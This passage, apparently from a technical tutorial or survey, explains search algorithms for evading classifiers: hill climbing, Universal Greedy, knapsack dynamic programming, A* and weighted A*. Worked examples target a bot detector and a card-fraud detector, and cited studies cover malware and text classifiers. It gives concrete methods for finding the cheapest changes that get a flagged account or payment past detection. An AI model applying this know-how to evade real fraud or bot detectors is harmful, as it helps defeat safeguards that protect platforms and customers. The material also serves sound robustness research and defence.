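| Replies up 1, $6 | 0.15 | **0.15** | 0.03 |

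The search switches to a browser, raises replies and then raises age. The final score is −0.2 and the total cost is $14, which is less than $16 but more than the $13 minimum. At first, switching to a browser lowers the score the most per dollar, but it leaves more of the score to remove, and the remaining moves lower it less per dollar. On a detector this small, the search needs ten queries, only four fewer than uniform-cost search, which is guaranteed to find the minimum.

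Neither rule is always cheaper. An attacker might want a score of −1.1 or lower, which corresponds to 75% confidence that the account is human. The lowest-score rule then adds one age step to its earlier route, for a total cost of $19, the minimum. Universal Greedy adds two age steps, for a total cost of $20.

Universal Greedy's choices also depend on the scale of the score. Kireev and colleagues apply their formula to a probability between 0 and 1, whereas the table above uses the raw score. In logistic regression, switching to mobile lowers the probability of a bot from 93% to 52%, or 4.1 percentage points per dollar. Switching to a browser lowers it to 75%, or 3.6 points per dollar. With probabilities, Universal Greedy therefore starts with mobile and continues with replies, for a total cost of $16. The lowest-score rule makes the same choices on both scales, because a lower raw score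 always means a lower probability.

At the second step of this example, raising age also gets the account through, at a total cost of $13, but the lowest-score rule discards that option because raising replies gives a lower score. Returning the cheapest of all the neighbours that get through would have saved $3 without any extra queries. The same change would not help Universal Greedy, because none of the records it scores gets through for less than $14.

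A tighter budget can also lead the search to a cheaper answer. With a budget of $15, the lowest-score search has too little left to raise replies after switching to mobile, so it raises age and finds the $13 answer. The attacker can therefore repeat the search with a budget just below the last price until it fails. But a failure doesn't prove that nothing cheaper exists. With a budget of $13, Universal Greedy spends $11 on switching to a browser and raising replies, and the remaining $2 doesn't cover any move that would get the account through.

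### Restarts, shortcuts and undoing changes

Hill climbing makes the same choices each time it starts from the same record, unless it breaks ties at random. *Random restarts* are a common way to get different answers. In other applications, the search can restart from any random point, but here it has to start from the attacker's own record because the costs depend on it. The attacker can make one or two random moves from that record before the search takes over. If the small detector's owner first raises age, the lowest-score rule then selects the switch to mobile, and the record gets through for $13. Starting with replies leads to the $16 answer again. The attacker keeps the cheapest result, and the number of queries grows with the number of restarts.

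When many neighbours would be good enough, the search can save queries by checking them one at a time and taking the first that lowers the score. The answer then depends heavily on the order. If the attacker checks mobile, then the other apps, then age, the search finds the $13 answer in three queries, not counting the one that scores the starting account. If the attacker checks age, then replies, then apps, the search raises age and replies to their highest buckets, and the answer costs $27. This shortcut makes more sense when there are thousands of neighbours and the attacker has a good guess about which to try first.

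Attacks on text often use a similar shortcut. They measure each word's importance once, for example by deleting the word and seeing how the score changes. They then replace the words in order of importance, each with its best synonym, until the decision flips. The number of queries grows with W × K instead of W² × K. On the Yelp reviews, Yoo and colleagues found that ranking the words by deletion reduced the average from 810 queries to 189, while the success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.7%. Choosing the words in random order took only 61 queries and still succeeded 29.9% of the time. Choosing good synonyms therefore contributed more to the success than the order of the words did.

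For a linear classifier in which every feature can change to any value in one step, the search needs to measure the effect of each change only once, because that effect does not depend on the other features. With a non-linear classifier, the first change may alter the effect of the second, so a ranking made at the start of the search can become out of date.

A final pass can remove unnecessary changes. The attacker undoes each change in turn and leaves it undone if the record still gets through. Suppose a random search on the small detector raises age, then raises replies, then switches to mobile, for a total of $19. Undoing the reply step saves $6 and leaves the $13 answer. Undoing the age step first saves only $3 and makes the reply step necessary, so it is better to try undoing the most expensive changes first. The pass cannot improve the $14 and $16 answers above, because the account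 would need every change in them. Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters relied mainly on undoing changes in this way, but it could also replace two changes with one, which a simple pass cannot do.

### Earlier attacks as versions of the same search

Kulynych and colleagues showed in 2018 that many attacks on text, malware and recommendation systems, often presented as separate algorithms, were the same search with different moves and ranking rules. Their examples include attacks on text classifiers by Papernot and colleagues (2016), Liang and colleagues (2018), Gao and colleagues (2018) and Ebrahimi and colleagues (2018). Grosse and colleagues (2016) attacked malware detectors, and Jia and Gong (2018) altered users' app data so that a classifier could not infer private information about them. Overdorf and colleagues (2018) studied how people could change the outcome of credit scoring. The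 table adds two rows for later work by Kireev and colleagues and by Eykholt and colleagues.

| Attack | Target | Moves | Ranking | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | text | replace a word | gradient | hill climbing |
| Liang and colleagues | text | insert a phrase, remove a word, alter a character | gradient | hill climbing |
| Gao and colleagues | text | replace, insert or delete a character | score | hill climbing |
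| Ebrahimi and colleagues | text | replace, insert or delete a character or word | gradient | beam search |
| Grosse and colleagues | malware | switch a yes/no feature | gradient | hill climbing |
| Jia and Gong | app data | add or change an item | gradient | hill climbing |
| Overdorf and colleagues | credit scoring | change a category | cost so far | uniform-cost search |
| Kireev and colleagues | card fraud, bots, loans | change one feature to any value | score drop per dollar | hill climbing |
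| Eykholt and colleagues | mortgages, domain names, malware | chosen by the user | score or distance to a target | beam search or simulated annealing |

Some attacks use the gradient of the score to predict which move will help, instead of scoring every neighbour. This requires white-box access, but the search is otherwise the same. The moves must also preserve whatever makes the input useful to the attacker. Grosse and colleagues, for example, only added features to a malicious program, because removing one might have stopped the program from working.

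The table makes some of these attacks look more alike than they are. It lists Gao and colleagues under hill climbing, but Yoo and colleagues describe Gao's attack as ranking the words once at the start, which is a different algorithm that needs far fewer queries on long texts. Describing the attacks in the same terms is still useful because it separates the changes an attack can make from the way it searches through them. Yoo and colleagues point out that new attacks on text often changed both at once. If an attack with a new search also allows more synonyms, a higher success rate may have nothing to do with the search.

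Some attacks, such as *genetic algorithms*, do not fit the scheme. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of records and combines pairs of them, so a new record may be many moves away from both of its parents. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, classes such methods as "meta-heuristic" attacks, which use optimisation methods inspired by nature and usually need many evaluations. On the same Yelp reviews, Yoo and colleagues found that a genetic algorithm used 5,098 queries on average, more than six times as many as hill climbing, and had a slightly lower success rate.

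The IBM researchers behind *URET* turned the common structure into a toolkit. The user chooses the permitted moves, how to score a record, how to rank the moves and which search to run. There are four ways to rank moves:

- Try every move and score the result, as in the hill climbing described above.
- Look up each move's average effect in a table, which the toolkit prepares in advance from sample records.
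- Ask a separately trained model which moves are likely to help.
- Choose at random.

Eykholt and colleagues tested these options on five classifiers that approve or reject US mortgage applications, using 2018 data. The attack could change up to two of seven categorical features and kept five candidates at a time.

| Classifier | Every move | Lookup table | Trained model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
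| Logistic regression | 100% | 69% | 88% | 34% |
| Decision tree | 92% | 89% | 81% | 38% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 58% | 26% | 52% | 14% |
| Random forest | 100% | 70% | 86% | 27% |
| Neural network | 100% | 94% | 71% | 36% |

Trying every move had the highest success rate on all five. The main reason to use a different ranking is speed. The random forest was slow to evaluate, and the trained model reduced the average time per application from 1.46 to 0.04 seconds. But on logistic regression, trying every move took only 0.007 seconds, and neither alternative was faster.

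This was an easy test for a search algorithm. Given the number of values each feature could take, an application had 22 neighbours and 207 possible versions with one or two changes, so the researchers could have checked them all. When the attack tried every move, its successes needed an average of 1.04 to 1.13 changes, depending on the classifier, so most needed only one. The results therefore mainly show how well each method finds the best first move, and provide little evidence of how well it finds longer sequences of changes.

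The toolkit can also combine hill climbing with a gradient attack. The gradient attack first calculates a row of numbers that would fool the classifier, without checking whether any real input could produce it. The search then looks for a real input as close as possible to that row. Eykholt and colleagues tried this on a classifier that recognises web addresses generated by malware. When the search tried every move, ranking by distance to the target row succeeded for 56% of addresses and took 23 seconds per address, compared with 85% and 0.4 seconds when ranking by the classifier's output. They think the success rate fell because no real address could match some of the targets.

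## When greedy steps reach the cheapest change and when they do not

When every move against the small detector took the same effort, the lowest-score rule disguised the starting account in the fewest possible moves. With dollar prices, neither that rule nor Universal Greedy found the $13 answer. Whether hill climbing finds the cheapest change depends on how the classifier combines its features and how the costs of the moves differ.

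### Additive scores with equal costs

A score is *additive* if each feature contributes its own points, whatever the values of the other features:

s(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Every linear classifier on one-hot inputs has this form. Suppose a feature can jump to any of its values in one move and all moves cost the same. Let dⱼ be the largest drop in the score from changing feature j, which is its current points minus the lowest entry in its part of the points table. For the starting account in the small detector, these drops are 2.5 for the app, 1.4 for age and 1.2 for replies.

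Hill climbing then always uses the fewest possible changes. To prove this, number the features so that d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ … ≥ dₙ. The search takes d₁ first. This leaves the other drops unchanged, so it takes d₂ next, then d₃, and after k moves it has lowered the score by d₁ + … + dₖ. Changing any k features lowers the score by at most the sum of their drops, which is no more than d₁ + … + dₖ. So if some change to k features flips the decision, hill climbing flips it within k moves.

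The proof also shows that hill climbing reaches the lowest possible score for every number of changes, so one run gives the whole curve of success against budget that Biggio and Roli recommend. A failed search also proves robustness, because if d₁ + … + dₖ is less than s(x), no change to k features can get the record past the classifier.

The same reasoning covers some tree ensembles. A *stump* is a decision tree with a single test, such as whether an account has more than 50 replies, and it adds one of two numbers to the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓₚ-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, group the stumps by the feature they test. Each group becomes a list of points for that feature, with one entry for each interval between cutoffs, so even thousands of stumps form a points table. One can then check whether K changes are enough by sorting the features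 by their largest possible drop and adding up the top K.

If a bucketed feature can move only one bucket at a time, the result also requires that each step in a feature lower the score by no more than the previous step did. The search can then always take the largest remaining drop immediately. In the small detector, replies meet this condition, with successive drops of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Age violates it, with drops of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, but the violation does not change the outcome in this detector.

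Hill climbing can take more moves than necessary if age bucket 2 is worth 0.9 points instead of 0.6. The age steps then lower the score by 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose the owner cannot switch apps and has to lose 1.5 points. One reply step and two age steps are enough, but hill climbing takes two reply steps first, because the second lowers the score by 0.2 and the first age step lowers it by only 0.1. It needs four or five moves instead of three, depending on how it breaks a tie.

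### Unequal prices and the knapsack problem

When changes have different prices, the attacker has to find the cheapest set whose drops in the score add up to at least s(x). This is a version of the *knapsack problem*, which asks for the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The price of a change corresponds to an item's weight, and the drop in the score corresponds to its value.

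If the attacker could buy a fraction of a change, it would be optimal to buy in order of drop per dollar, as Universal Greedy does. But nobody can switch 60% of the way to another card type, and the last purchase may lower the score by far more than necessary. There is no limit to how much this can waste. Suppose a record has to lose 1 point, and the attacker has three options:

- Change A lowers the score by 0.99 and costs $1.
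- Change B lowers it by 0.02 and costs $2.
- Change C lowers it by 1 and costs $50.

Universal Greedy buys A, then picks C over B because C lowers the score by 0.02 points per dollar and B by only 0.01. It spends $51, although A and B together cost $3. It would make the same choice if C lowered the score by 10 points for $500, and the total would then be $501. A simple fix is to count only the part of each drop that is still needed. After A, that part is 0.01 points for both B and C, and B is much cheaper. The fix would not have improved the $14 answer in the small detector, where the mistake came at the first step.

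Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is NP-complete even for stumps, by turning any knapsack problem into an attack. For each item they create a feature with one stump, which lowers the score by the item's value once the feature has moved far enough. In the simplest case, that distance is the item's weight. The value the knapsack must reach becomes the starting score, and the weight limit becomes the largest total distance allowed. A change within that limit gets the record past the classifier only if the knapsack problem has a solution. The proof applies to the L1 distance and similar measures that add up the sizes of the changes, and the same construction works for prices. It doesn't apply to the number of features changed, where sorting is enough to solve the problem.

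Knapsack problems are often easy in practice despite this result. If all prices are whole numbers, one can find the exact answer by filling in a table. Let D(c, j) be the largest drop that the attacker can get from the first j features for at most c dollars. Then

D(c, j) = max [drop(v) + D(c − price(v), j − 1)],

where v ranges over the values that feature j can take, including its current value at no cost. Each column of the table uses only the column before it. Some of the rows for the small detector are:

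| Budget | App only | App and age | App, age and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| $10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $12 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $13 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The account has to lose 2.6 points, which takes a budget of at least $13. The amount of computation grows with the budget in dollars rather than with the number of possible records. The method is therefore *pseudo-polynomial*, so it becomes slow only when the prices are large or very finely graded. In the Twitter experiment with real prices, the attacker could change four features and the highest minimum cost was $281.60. A table in cents would have about 28,000 rows, which an ordinary computer can fill almost instantly.

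When costs don't fit the grid, a defender should round them down so that the computed minimum cost is never higher than the true one. Wang and colleagues round distances in the same cautious direction, so their method never certifies a vulnerable record, though it may fail to certify a robust one.

A defender with an additive model and known prices therefore has little reason to settle for hill climbing's answer. For other models, the knapsack comparison can be misleading about why the problem is hard. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on categorical inputs as an NP-hard knapsack problem. But its budget is a number of changed features, so every item has the same weight, and sorting would solve the problem if the score were additive. The problem is hard because the attacks target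 neural networks, in which the effect of one change depends on the others.

### Local minima

Two changes *interact* if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A fraud detector might find it suspicious when a foreign card is used with a domestic device, or a domestic card with a foreign device, but see nothing unusual in a payment where both are foreign. Suppose it gives these scores:

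| | Domestic device | Foreign device |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic card | 1 | 1.5 |
| Foreign card | 1.5 | −1 |

A payment with a domestic card and device is a *local minimum* because both of its neighbours have higher scores. Textbook hill climbing therefore fails. The version with a queue of one changes either the card or the device, which raises the score to 1.5, and then changes the other, which lowers the score to −1 and gets the payment through.

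This success depends on the search having no easier move to make. Suppose the detector also has two yes/no features that each lower the score by 0.2 when changed, and that the attacker can undo any change. The search first changes both, which brings the score to 0.6. Undoing one of them raises the score only to 0.8, whereas changing the card would raise it to 1.1, so the search undoes the one it changed first. It has then run out of easier moves, so it changes the card and the device and gets through after five moves, although two would have been enough. With ten small features that each lower the score by 0.05, which together are not enough to get the payment through, the search can pass through dozens of combinations before it tries the card. If each feature may change only once, the search cannot cycle through combinations this way, but it still makes all the small improvements first.

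Allowing moves that change two features at once gets the search past this trap. In the Twitter detector, this adds at most 378 pairs to the 28 single moves. If three features have to change together, the search also needs up to 3,276 triples, and larger groups add even more combinations.

Bao and colleagues describe another partial remedy, *forward stepwise greedy search*. In each round, it tries every candidate change together with every subset of the changes made so far, so it can drop an early change that no longer helps. The number of subsets doubles each round, so with N features of M possible values each, choosing the next change after t earlier ones takes about (N − t) × M × 2ᵗ queries. In one of their datasets, each network attack report has 20 log entries, and each entry has 1,103 possible replacements. The first change there takes about 22,000 queries, and the fifth takes about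 282,000.

### Plateaus in tree ensembles

Tree ensembles can produce flat stretches several buckets wide. If a feature has 20 buckets and the trees split at only three of the 19 edges between them, crossing any of the other 16 edges does not change the score. A record in the middle of such a *plateau* may have no neighbour with a different score. Textbook hill climbing then stops, while the version with a queue of one has to choose among neighbours with equal scores and may move in the wrong direction.

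The greedy search that Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) describe in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* avoids these plateaus by letting a feature jump to any value. It needs to try only one value for each interval between cutoffs, but an ensemble with thousands of trees may have very many intervals, and running the whole ensemble on every candidate would be slow. The search instead goes through each tree once, following only the branches that the record can reach by changing at most one feature. For each leaf it reaches, it stores the feature that would have to change, the interval it would have to move to, and the leaf's value. Combining these results across the trees gives the best single change. This traversal requires white-box access.

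Jumps do not help if a tree lowers the score only for a combination of changes. Suppose a tree subtracts 3 points from the score of accounts that are older than two years and have more than 100 replies. For a new account with few replies, changing either feature alone does not earn the subtraction, however large the jump. If neither change alone lowers the score through the other trees, hill climbing does not take the first step toward the combination.

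The cheapest change that fools a single decision tree is easy to find exactly. Each leaf corresponds to a range of values for every feature, so an attacker can work out the cheapest way to reach each leaf and pick the cheapest one where the record is accepted. Wang and colleagues show that the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of leaves and the number of features. An ensemble is harder because the record ends up in one leaf of every tree, and an account age that leads to a favourable leaf in one tree may lead to an unfavourable one in another.

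### Why tree ensembles are hard in the worst case

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to determine whether a tree ensemble lets any record through, however large the change needed. They do this by translating a well-known hard problem, *3-SAT*, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of three-part clauses, such as "a, or not b, or c". A clause is true if at least one of its parts is true. The task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true.

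With the signs reversed so that a higher score means "flag", the translation goes as follows:

1. Create one yes/no feature for each variable. A record then assigns true or false to every variable.
2. Build one tree for each clause, which asks about the clause's three variables in turn. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. For "a, or not b, or c", it is the path where a is false, b is true and c is false.
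3. Let m be the number of clauses. The leaf at the end of the false path adds m points, and every other leaf subtracts 1.
4. Add up the trees, and flag the record if the total is above 0.

If a record makes every clause true, each of the m trees subtracts 1 and the total is −m. If any clause is false, its tree adds m and the others can subtract at most m − 1, so the total is at least 1. A record therefore gets past the classifier only if it solves the 3-SAT problem. A fast method for finding such records for every tree ensemble would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method can do.

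Suppose there are two clauses: "a, or not b, or c" and "not a, or b, or c". A record with only b true makes the first clause false and the second true, so its score is 2 − 1 = 1. Making c true as well satisfies both clauses and lowers the score to −2.

A record with u false clauses has a score of (m + 1)u − m, so lowering the score means reducing the number of false clauses. Hill climbing on this classifier is therefore a familiar way of searching for 3-SAT solutions by changing one variable at a time. It often gets stuck on records where changing any one variable makes at least as many clauses false as it makes true.

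The proof shows that some tree ensembles are hard to attack, but those ensembles are built from hard logic problems, so we can infer little from it about ensembles trained to fit data. An attacker on a real system also usually knows that some records get through, because ordinary customers' records do. Knowing that a passing record exists does not make the cheapest one easy to find. If we add to the ensemble above an expensive change that always gets the record through, deciding whether a cheaper change works is still as hard as 3-SAT.

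Kantchelian and colleagues recognised that the search might be easier on trained ensembles, and tested this on models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They wrote the search for the smallest change as an optimisation problem and gave it to a general-purpose solver, which found exact answers for 100 images on a model of 1,000 boosted trees and on a random forest of 80 trees. They then trained another model of 1,000 trees on more than 11 million adversarial examples, and the solver was still running on it after a day. So ensembles of similar size can differ greatly in how hard they are to attack exactly, and training against attacks can make the exact answer harder to compute as well as making the model harder to fool.

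Another approach is to train the trees so that they interact less. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) require that whenever two trees use the same feature, their cutoffs are more than twice the attacker's maximum change apart. An attacker within that limit can use each feature against only one tree, so the effects on different trees add up. The attacker still has to decide which trees to attack. In one of their examples, adding 1 to a feature raises a tree's output from 0.2 to 0.3, while adding 5 to another raises it to 0.8, and either may be the better choice depending on the rest of the ensemble. This is again a knapsack problem, with at most one leaf chosen from each tree. It remains NP-hard for most distance measures, but a table like the one above solves it quickly in practice, up to a hundred times faster than existing methods for ordinary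 ensembles.

This approach suits continuous numbers better than categories. All cutoffs on a yes/no field are equivalent, so two trees that use the same field can never have cutoffs far enough apart. With one-hot encoding, each category could therefore appear in only one tree, which would severely restrict a model with a few important categories.

### Diminishing returns

Some interactions do less harm. If changes only ever overlap, so that each one helps less after others have already helped, greedy search cannot go too far wrong. Let F(S) be the drop in the score after making the set of changes S. F is *submodular* if, for any set A contained in a larger set B and any change i outside B,

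F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B).

A change adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger one. Suppose a payment triggers six warnings worth 1 point each, and the detector flags any score above 0. A new device removes warnings 1, 2 and 3. A new card removes warnings 4, 5 and 6. A new email address removes warnings 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Changes | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Device | 3 |
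| Card | 3 |
| Email | 4 |
| Device and email | 5 |
| Card and email | 5 |
| Device and card | 6 |
| All three | 6 |

Diminishing returns do not ensure that hill climbing finds the fewest changes. A new device lowers the score by 3 on its own, but only by 1 after a new email address, which has already removed two of the same warnings. Hill climbing changes the email address first because that has the largest effect. It then has to change the device and the card as well, although those two changes alone would have been enough.

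Diminishing returns limit how far hill climbing can fall behind. If F is submodular and no change ever raises the score, then k greedy changes achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest drop possible with k changes. Let D be that largest drop and g the drop achieved so far. Adding all k of the best changes to the current record would bring the drop to at least D. Because returns diminish, at least one of those changes must add (D − g)/k or more on its own, and the greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step therefore removes at least 1/k of the remaining shortfall, D − g. After k steps the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × D, which is never more than D/e. For two changes the guarantee rises to 75% of the best drop, and in the example hill climbing achieves 5 of 6 points, or 83%.

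This guarantee covers how far the score falls within a fixed number of changes. The decision may not flip, because 63% of a sufficient drop may leave the record flagged. The guarantee also does not account for prices. If the search is allowed more changes, the same argument gives a limit on how many it needs. In the example, the shortfall is at most 6 × (1/2)ᵗ after t changes. Since all the points are whole numbers, the shortfall must be zero once this bound falls below 1, which happens at t = 3. The limit on the number of changes is weaker for scores with finer gradations, because a small remaining shortfall can still keep the record above the threshold.

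The scale of the score also matters. In logistic regression, the raw score is additive, but the probability has increasing returns when the classifier is very confident. Lowering the raw score from 6 to 3 reduces the probability from 99.8% to 95.3%, and lowering it by another 3 reduces the probability to 50%. When all changes have equal costs, hill climbing makes the same choices on either scale, so the guarantee for the raw score still applies.

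Researchers proved in 2018 that the effect of replacing words is submodular for simplified versions of some popular neural text classifiers, meaning that a replacement adds no more after other replacements than it would without them. In a convolutional classifier, for example, each filter responds to a certain pattern, and the classifier uses only the filter's strongest response in the whole text. Once one replacement triggers a filter, another that triggers it equally strongly adds nothing. The proof requires, among other things, that each filter read stretches of text that don't overlap and that stronger responses from all the filters push the output in the same direction. For a recurrent classifier, which reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward, the summary must be a single number that responds less and less to further increases in its input.

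Practical classifiers usually break these conditions. Their filters read overlapping stretches of the input and can raise or lower the score, and their summaries consist of hundreds of numbers. A filter that looks for a phrase may hardly respond until two words have changed, so the second change has a larger effect than the first. The same problem occurs in the payment example, where changing the card or the device alone raises the score by 0.5, but changing both lowers it by 2. Increasing returns also occur in trees where only combinations of changes lower the score, so the guarantee does not cover tree ensembles in general.

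### How easily an attacker can change a categorical decision

Few classifiers are exactly submodular, so later work has looked at how close they come. The usual measure is a number γ such that the separate drops from any group of changes add up to at least γ times their joint drop. The guarantee for greedy search then becomes 1 − e^(−γ). If two changes lower the score by 0.5 each but by 2 together, γ is at most 0.5, and the guaranteed share falls from 63% to at most 39%. For the card and the device, the separate drops add up to a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) build on this idea, called weak submodularity, in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*. They link how easily an attacker can evade a classifier to how regular the classifier's output is, and look for conditions under which the attack becomes a solvable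 problem.

Two years later, *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied similar reasoning to defence. It shows that certifying robustness on categorical inputs is NP-hard in general, but that greedy exploration can do it efficiently if the classifier meets a mild smoothness condition. How useful the certificate is to a defender depends on how tightly that condition limits the joint effect of several changes. A tree ensemble's output can jump by several points at a single edge, so the condition may hold only with a limit too loose to be useful.

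FEAT, Bao and colleagues' attack on high-dimensional categories, has a different kind of guarantee. It treats each feature as a slot machine with an unknown average payout and learns from repeated trials which features lower the score most. It limits these trials to a few features with large gradients. In theory, its *regret*, the total payout lost by not always playing the best machine, grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. But this bound compares FEAT with the best single feature, not the best combination, so it does not limit how far the result is from the cheapest change.

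The regret bound also assumes that rewards stay stable, but each change to the record can alter the effect of the next. FEAT therefore restarts its estimates every few rounds. Bao and colleagues found in experiments that rewards were roughly stable between restarts, but acknowledge they have no proof of this. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

Later theoretical work tries to predict a classifier's weakness from its properties, without running an attack. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, propose a measure based on the classifier's sensitivity to each feature and on its decision boundary. An additive score shows why sensitivity matters. The starting account in the small detector can lose up to 5.1 points and has to lose 2.6. Changing the app alone removes 2.5,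 so the account needs only two changes. If ten features shared the 5.1 points equally, it would need six.

Changing more features does not always cost more. If six of the ten features cost $1 each to change, the account would get through for $6 instead of the current $13. A defender who spreads the points more evenly therefore also has to consider what each feature costs to change.

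## How close hill climbing comes to the true minimum

When a classifier adds up points for each feature value, researchers can find the minimum cost by sorting the features or by dynamic programming over budgets. For other classifiers, they need a search that checks every record with a lower cost than the one it returns. They can then compare the minimum with the cost of the record that hill climbing finds.

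### Searching in order of cost

Uniform-cost search keeps every record it reaches in a queue and always examines the cheapest one next. Every move adds to the cost, so a record always costs more than the one it was reached from. By the time the search examines a record at $13, it has examined every cheaper one, so the first record it examines that gets through has the minimum cost. The method needs only decision access, because it doesn't use the score to order the queue.

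In the small detector, the second record the search examines is the starting account with its age raised one bucket, a change that costs $3. Switching that account to mobile gets it past the detector for a total of $13, so the cheapest answer enters the queue almost immediately. The search can't accept it yet, because another change might work for $11 or $12. It examines eleven more records before ruling this out.

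### An estimate that is never too high

A* search avoids some of this work by estimating how much each record still has to pay. It ranks records by g(x) + h(x), where g(x) is the cost so far and h(x) the estimated cost of getting through from there. For a linear classifier, Kulynych and colleagues use the estimate

h(x) = |s(x)| / ‖w‖_q

for flagged records, and zero for records that get through. It applies when the cost of a move is the L_p distance between the two encoded rows, and q is the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the L1 distance, ‖w‖_q is the largest weight, ignoring signs. For the L∞ distance, it is the sum of all the weights, again ignoring signs.

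The proof that this estimate is never too high takes two lines. Let x* be the cheapest record that gets through from a flagged record x. Then

s(x) ≤ s(x) − s(x*) = w · (x − x*) ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖x − x*‖_p,

‖x − x*‖_p ≤ C(x, x*).

The first line uses s(x*) ≤ 0 and then Hölder's inequality. For the L1 distance, this inequality means that the score changes by at most the largest weight times the total change in the row. The second line holds because a path is never shorter than the straight line between its ends. Dividing the first line by ‖w‖_q and combining it with the second gives h(x) ≤ C(x, x*).

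This property makes A* exact. When the search takes a record from the queue and that record gets past the classifier, every remaining record has an equal or higher total of cost and estimate. Since the estimates are never too high, any successful record reached from those would have at least as high a cost.

An estimate of zero is never too high, but it turns A* into uniform-cost search, so the estimate has to be reasonably large to save any work. With the Twitter detector, the L1 estimate averaged 2.18, against a cost of 2 per move. The L∞ estimate averaged only 0.059, against a cost of 1 per move, and A* took as long as uniform-cost search.

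For dollar prices, a points table allows a similar estimate, which divides the score by the largest drop per dollar from any single move. In the small detector, that drop is 0.30 points per dollar, from replacing automation software with a browser. No sequence of moves can exceed that rate, so the changes to the starting account must cost at least 2.6 / 0.30 = $8.67.

### Giving up some certainty for speed

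*Weighted A\** multiplies the estimate by a number ε greater than 1, which makes the search favour records that seem close to evading the classifier. The cost of its answer is at most ε times the minimum. This is because, for any record in the queue on the lowest-cost route, the cost so far plus ε times the estimate is at most ε times the minimum cost. The search accepts an answer only if nothing in the queue ranks ahead of it, so the answer's cost cannot exceed that bound.

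The table compares the searches on the small detector, using dollar prices and the estimate above.

| Search | Records examined before the answer | Cost found | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost | 13 | $13 | the minimum |
| A* | 9 or 10, depending on a tie | $13 | the minimum |
| Weighted A*, ε = 2 | 6 | $13 | at most twice the minimum |
| Hill climbing, largest drop per dollar | 3 | $14 | none |
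| Hill climbing, lowest score | 2 | $16 | none |

Weighted A* finds the minimum here, although its guarantee allows an answer as high as $26. It also found the minimum in the larger Twitter experiment, where its guarantee again allowed a higher answer.

### The Twitter bot detector

Kulynych and colleagues trained their logistic regression on 1,160 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers and tested it on another 129. It flagged 41 of the test accounts as bots. A* then found the minimum for each of the 41, with every change weighted equally. The minimums averaged 2.2 changes to flip the decision and 3.9 to reach 75% confidence, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.7.

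Hill climbing found the minimum for every account when it only had to flip the decision. When it had to reach 75% confidence, it sometimes exceeded the minimum, but its result was never more than 1.2 times the minimum (for example, six changes where five would have been enough). It was also far faster than the two exact searches, A* and uniform-cost search. A* examined up to 32 times fewer records than uniform-cost search, but reaching 75% confidence could still take up to 100 times as long as flipping the decision.

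Not every search would have done this well. With random numbers in place of its estimate, A* returned answers with up to 11 times the minimum cost.

Weighted A* did as well as hill climbing. With ε between 2 and 10, it always found the minimum cost for flipping the decision, and at 75% confidence its results were at most 1.2 times the minimum. A shorter version of the study covered the full dataset instead of only the test accounts. Most answers in that version had the minimum cost even with ε = 1000, where the search relies almost entirely on the estimate of the remaining cost, and the worst answer had 1.5 times the minimum.

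A sample of 41 accounts cannot rule out occasional failures. If hill climbing missed the minimum for 7% of such accounts, a sample of this size would still contain no misses about one time in twenty. The linear model is a bigger limitation, because it makes the test easy. When the score is additive and each move shifts a feature by one bucket and counts equally, hill climbing can miss the minimum only where a move that lowers the score a little must come before one that lowers it more. The experiment shows that such cases rarely mattered on this detector, but it provides no evidence about classifiers whose features interact.

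The hill climbing in this test ranked neighbours by the estimate A* uses, which takes the model's weights to compute. On this detector, ranking by the model's score gives the same order, so an attacker who could see only the score would have done equally well.

Kulynych and colleagues also tried A* on a support vector machine, a non-linear classifier that was as accurate as the logistic regression. They replaced the weights with the gradient of the score at each record. The resulting cost estimate can be too high, so A* is no longer guaranteed to find the minimum cost, but every answer it returned matched the minimum found by uniform-cost search. Computing the gradients took so long that A* saved time only when ε was above 2.

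### Card payments and unequal prices

In 2023, Kireev and colleagues tested hill climbing under less favourable conditions, with unequal prices and non-linear classifiers. They compared the Universal Greedy rule, which chooses the change that lowers the score most per dollar, with uniform-cost search. The targets were logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data.

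On TabNet, the adversarial examples that Universal Greedy found cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Over all three models the average was 1.80 times the minimum, but the median was 1, so at least half of the examples had the minimum cost. A few cost over 100 times the minimum, and such outliers can account for the whole gap between the median and the average. For example, if four examples in a thousand cost 200 times the minimum and the rest cost the minimum, the average would be 1.80.

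In the card-fraud data, an attacker could change only three features: the device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. In the extreme cases, where the search's answer cost over 100 times the minimum, the search must have changed the card type when a new device or email domain would have been enough.

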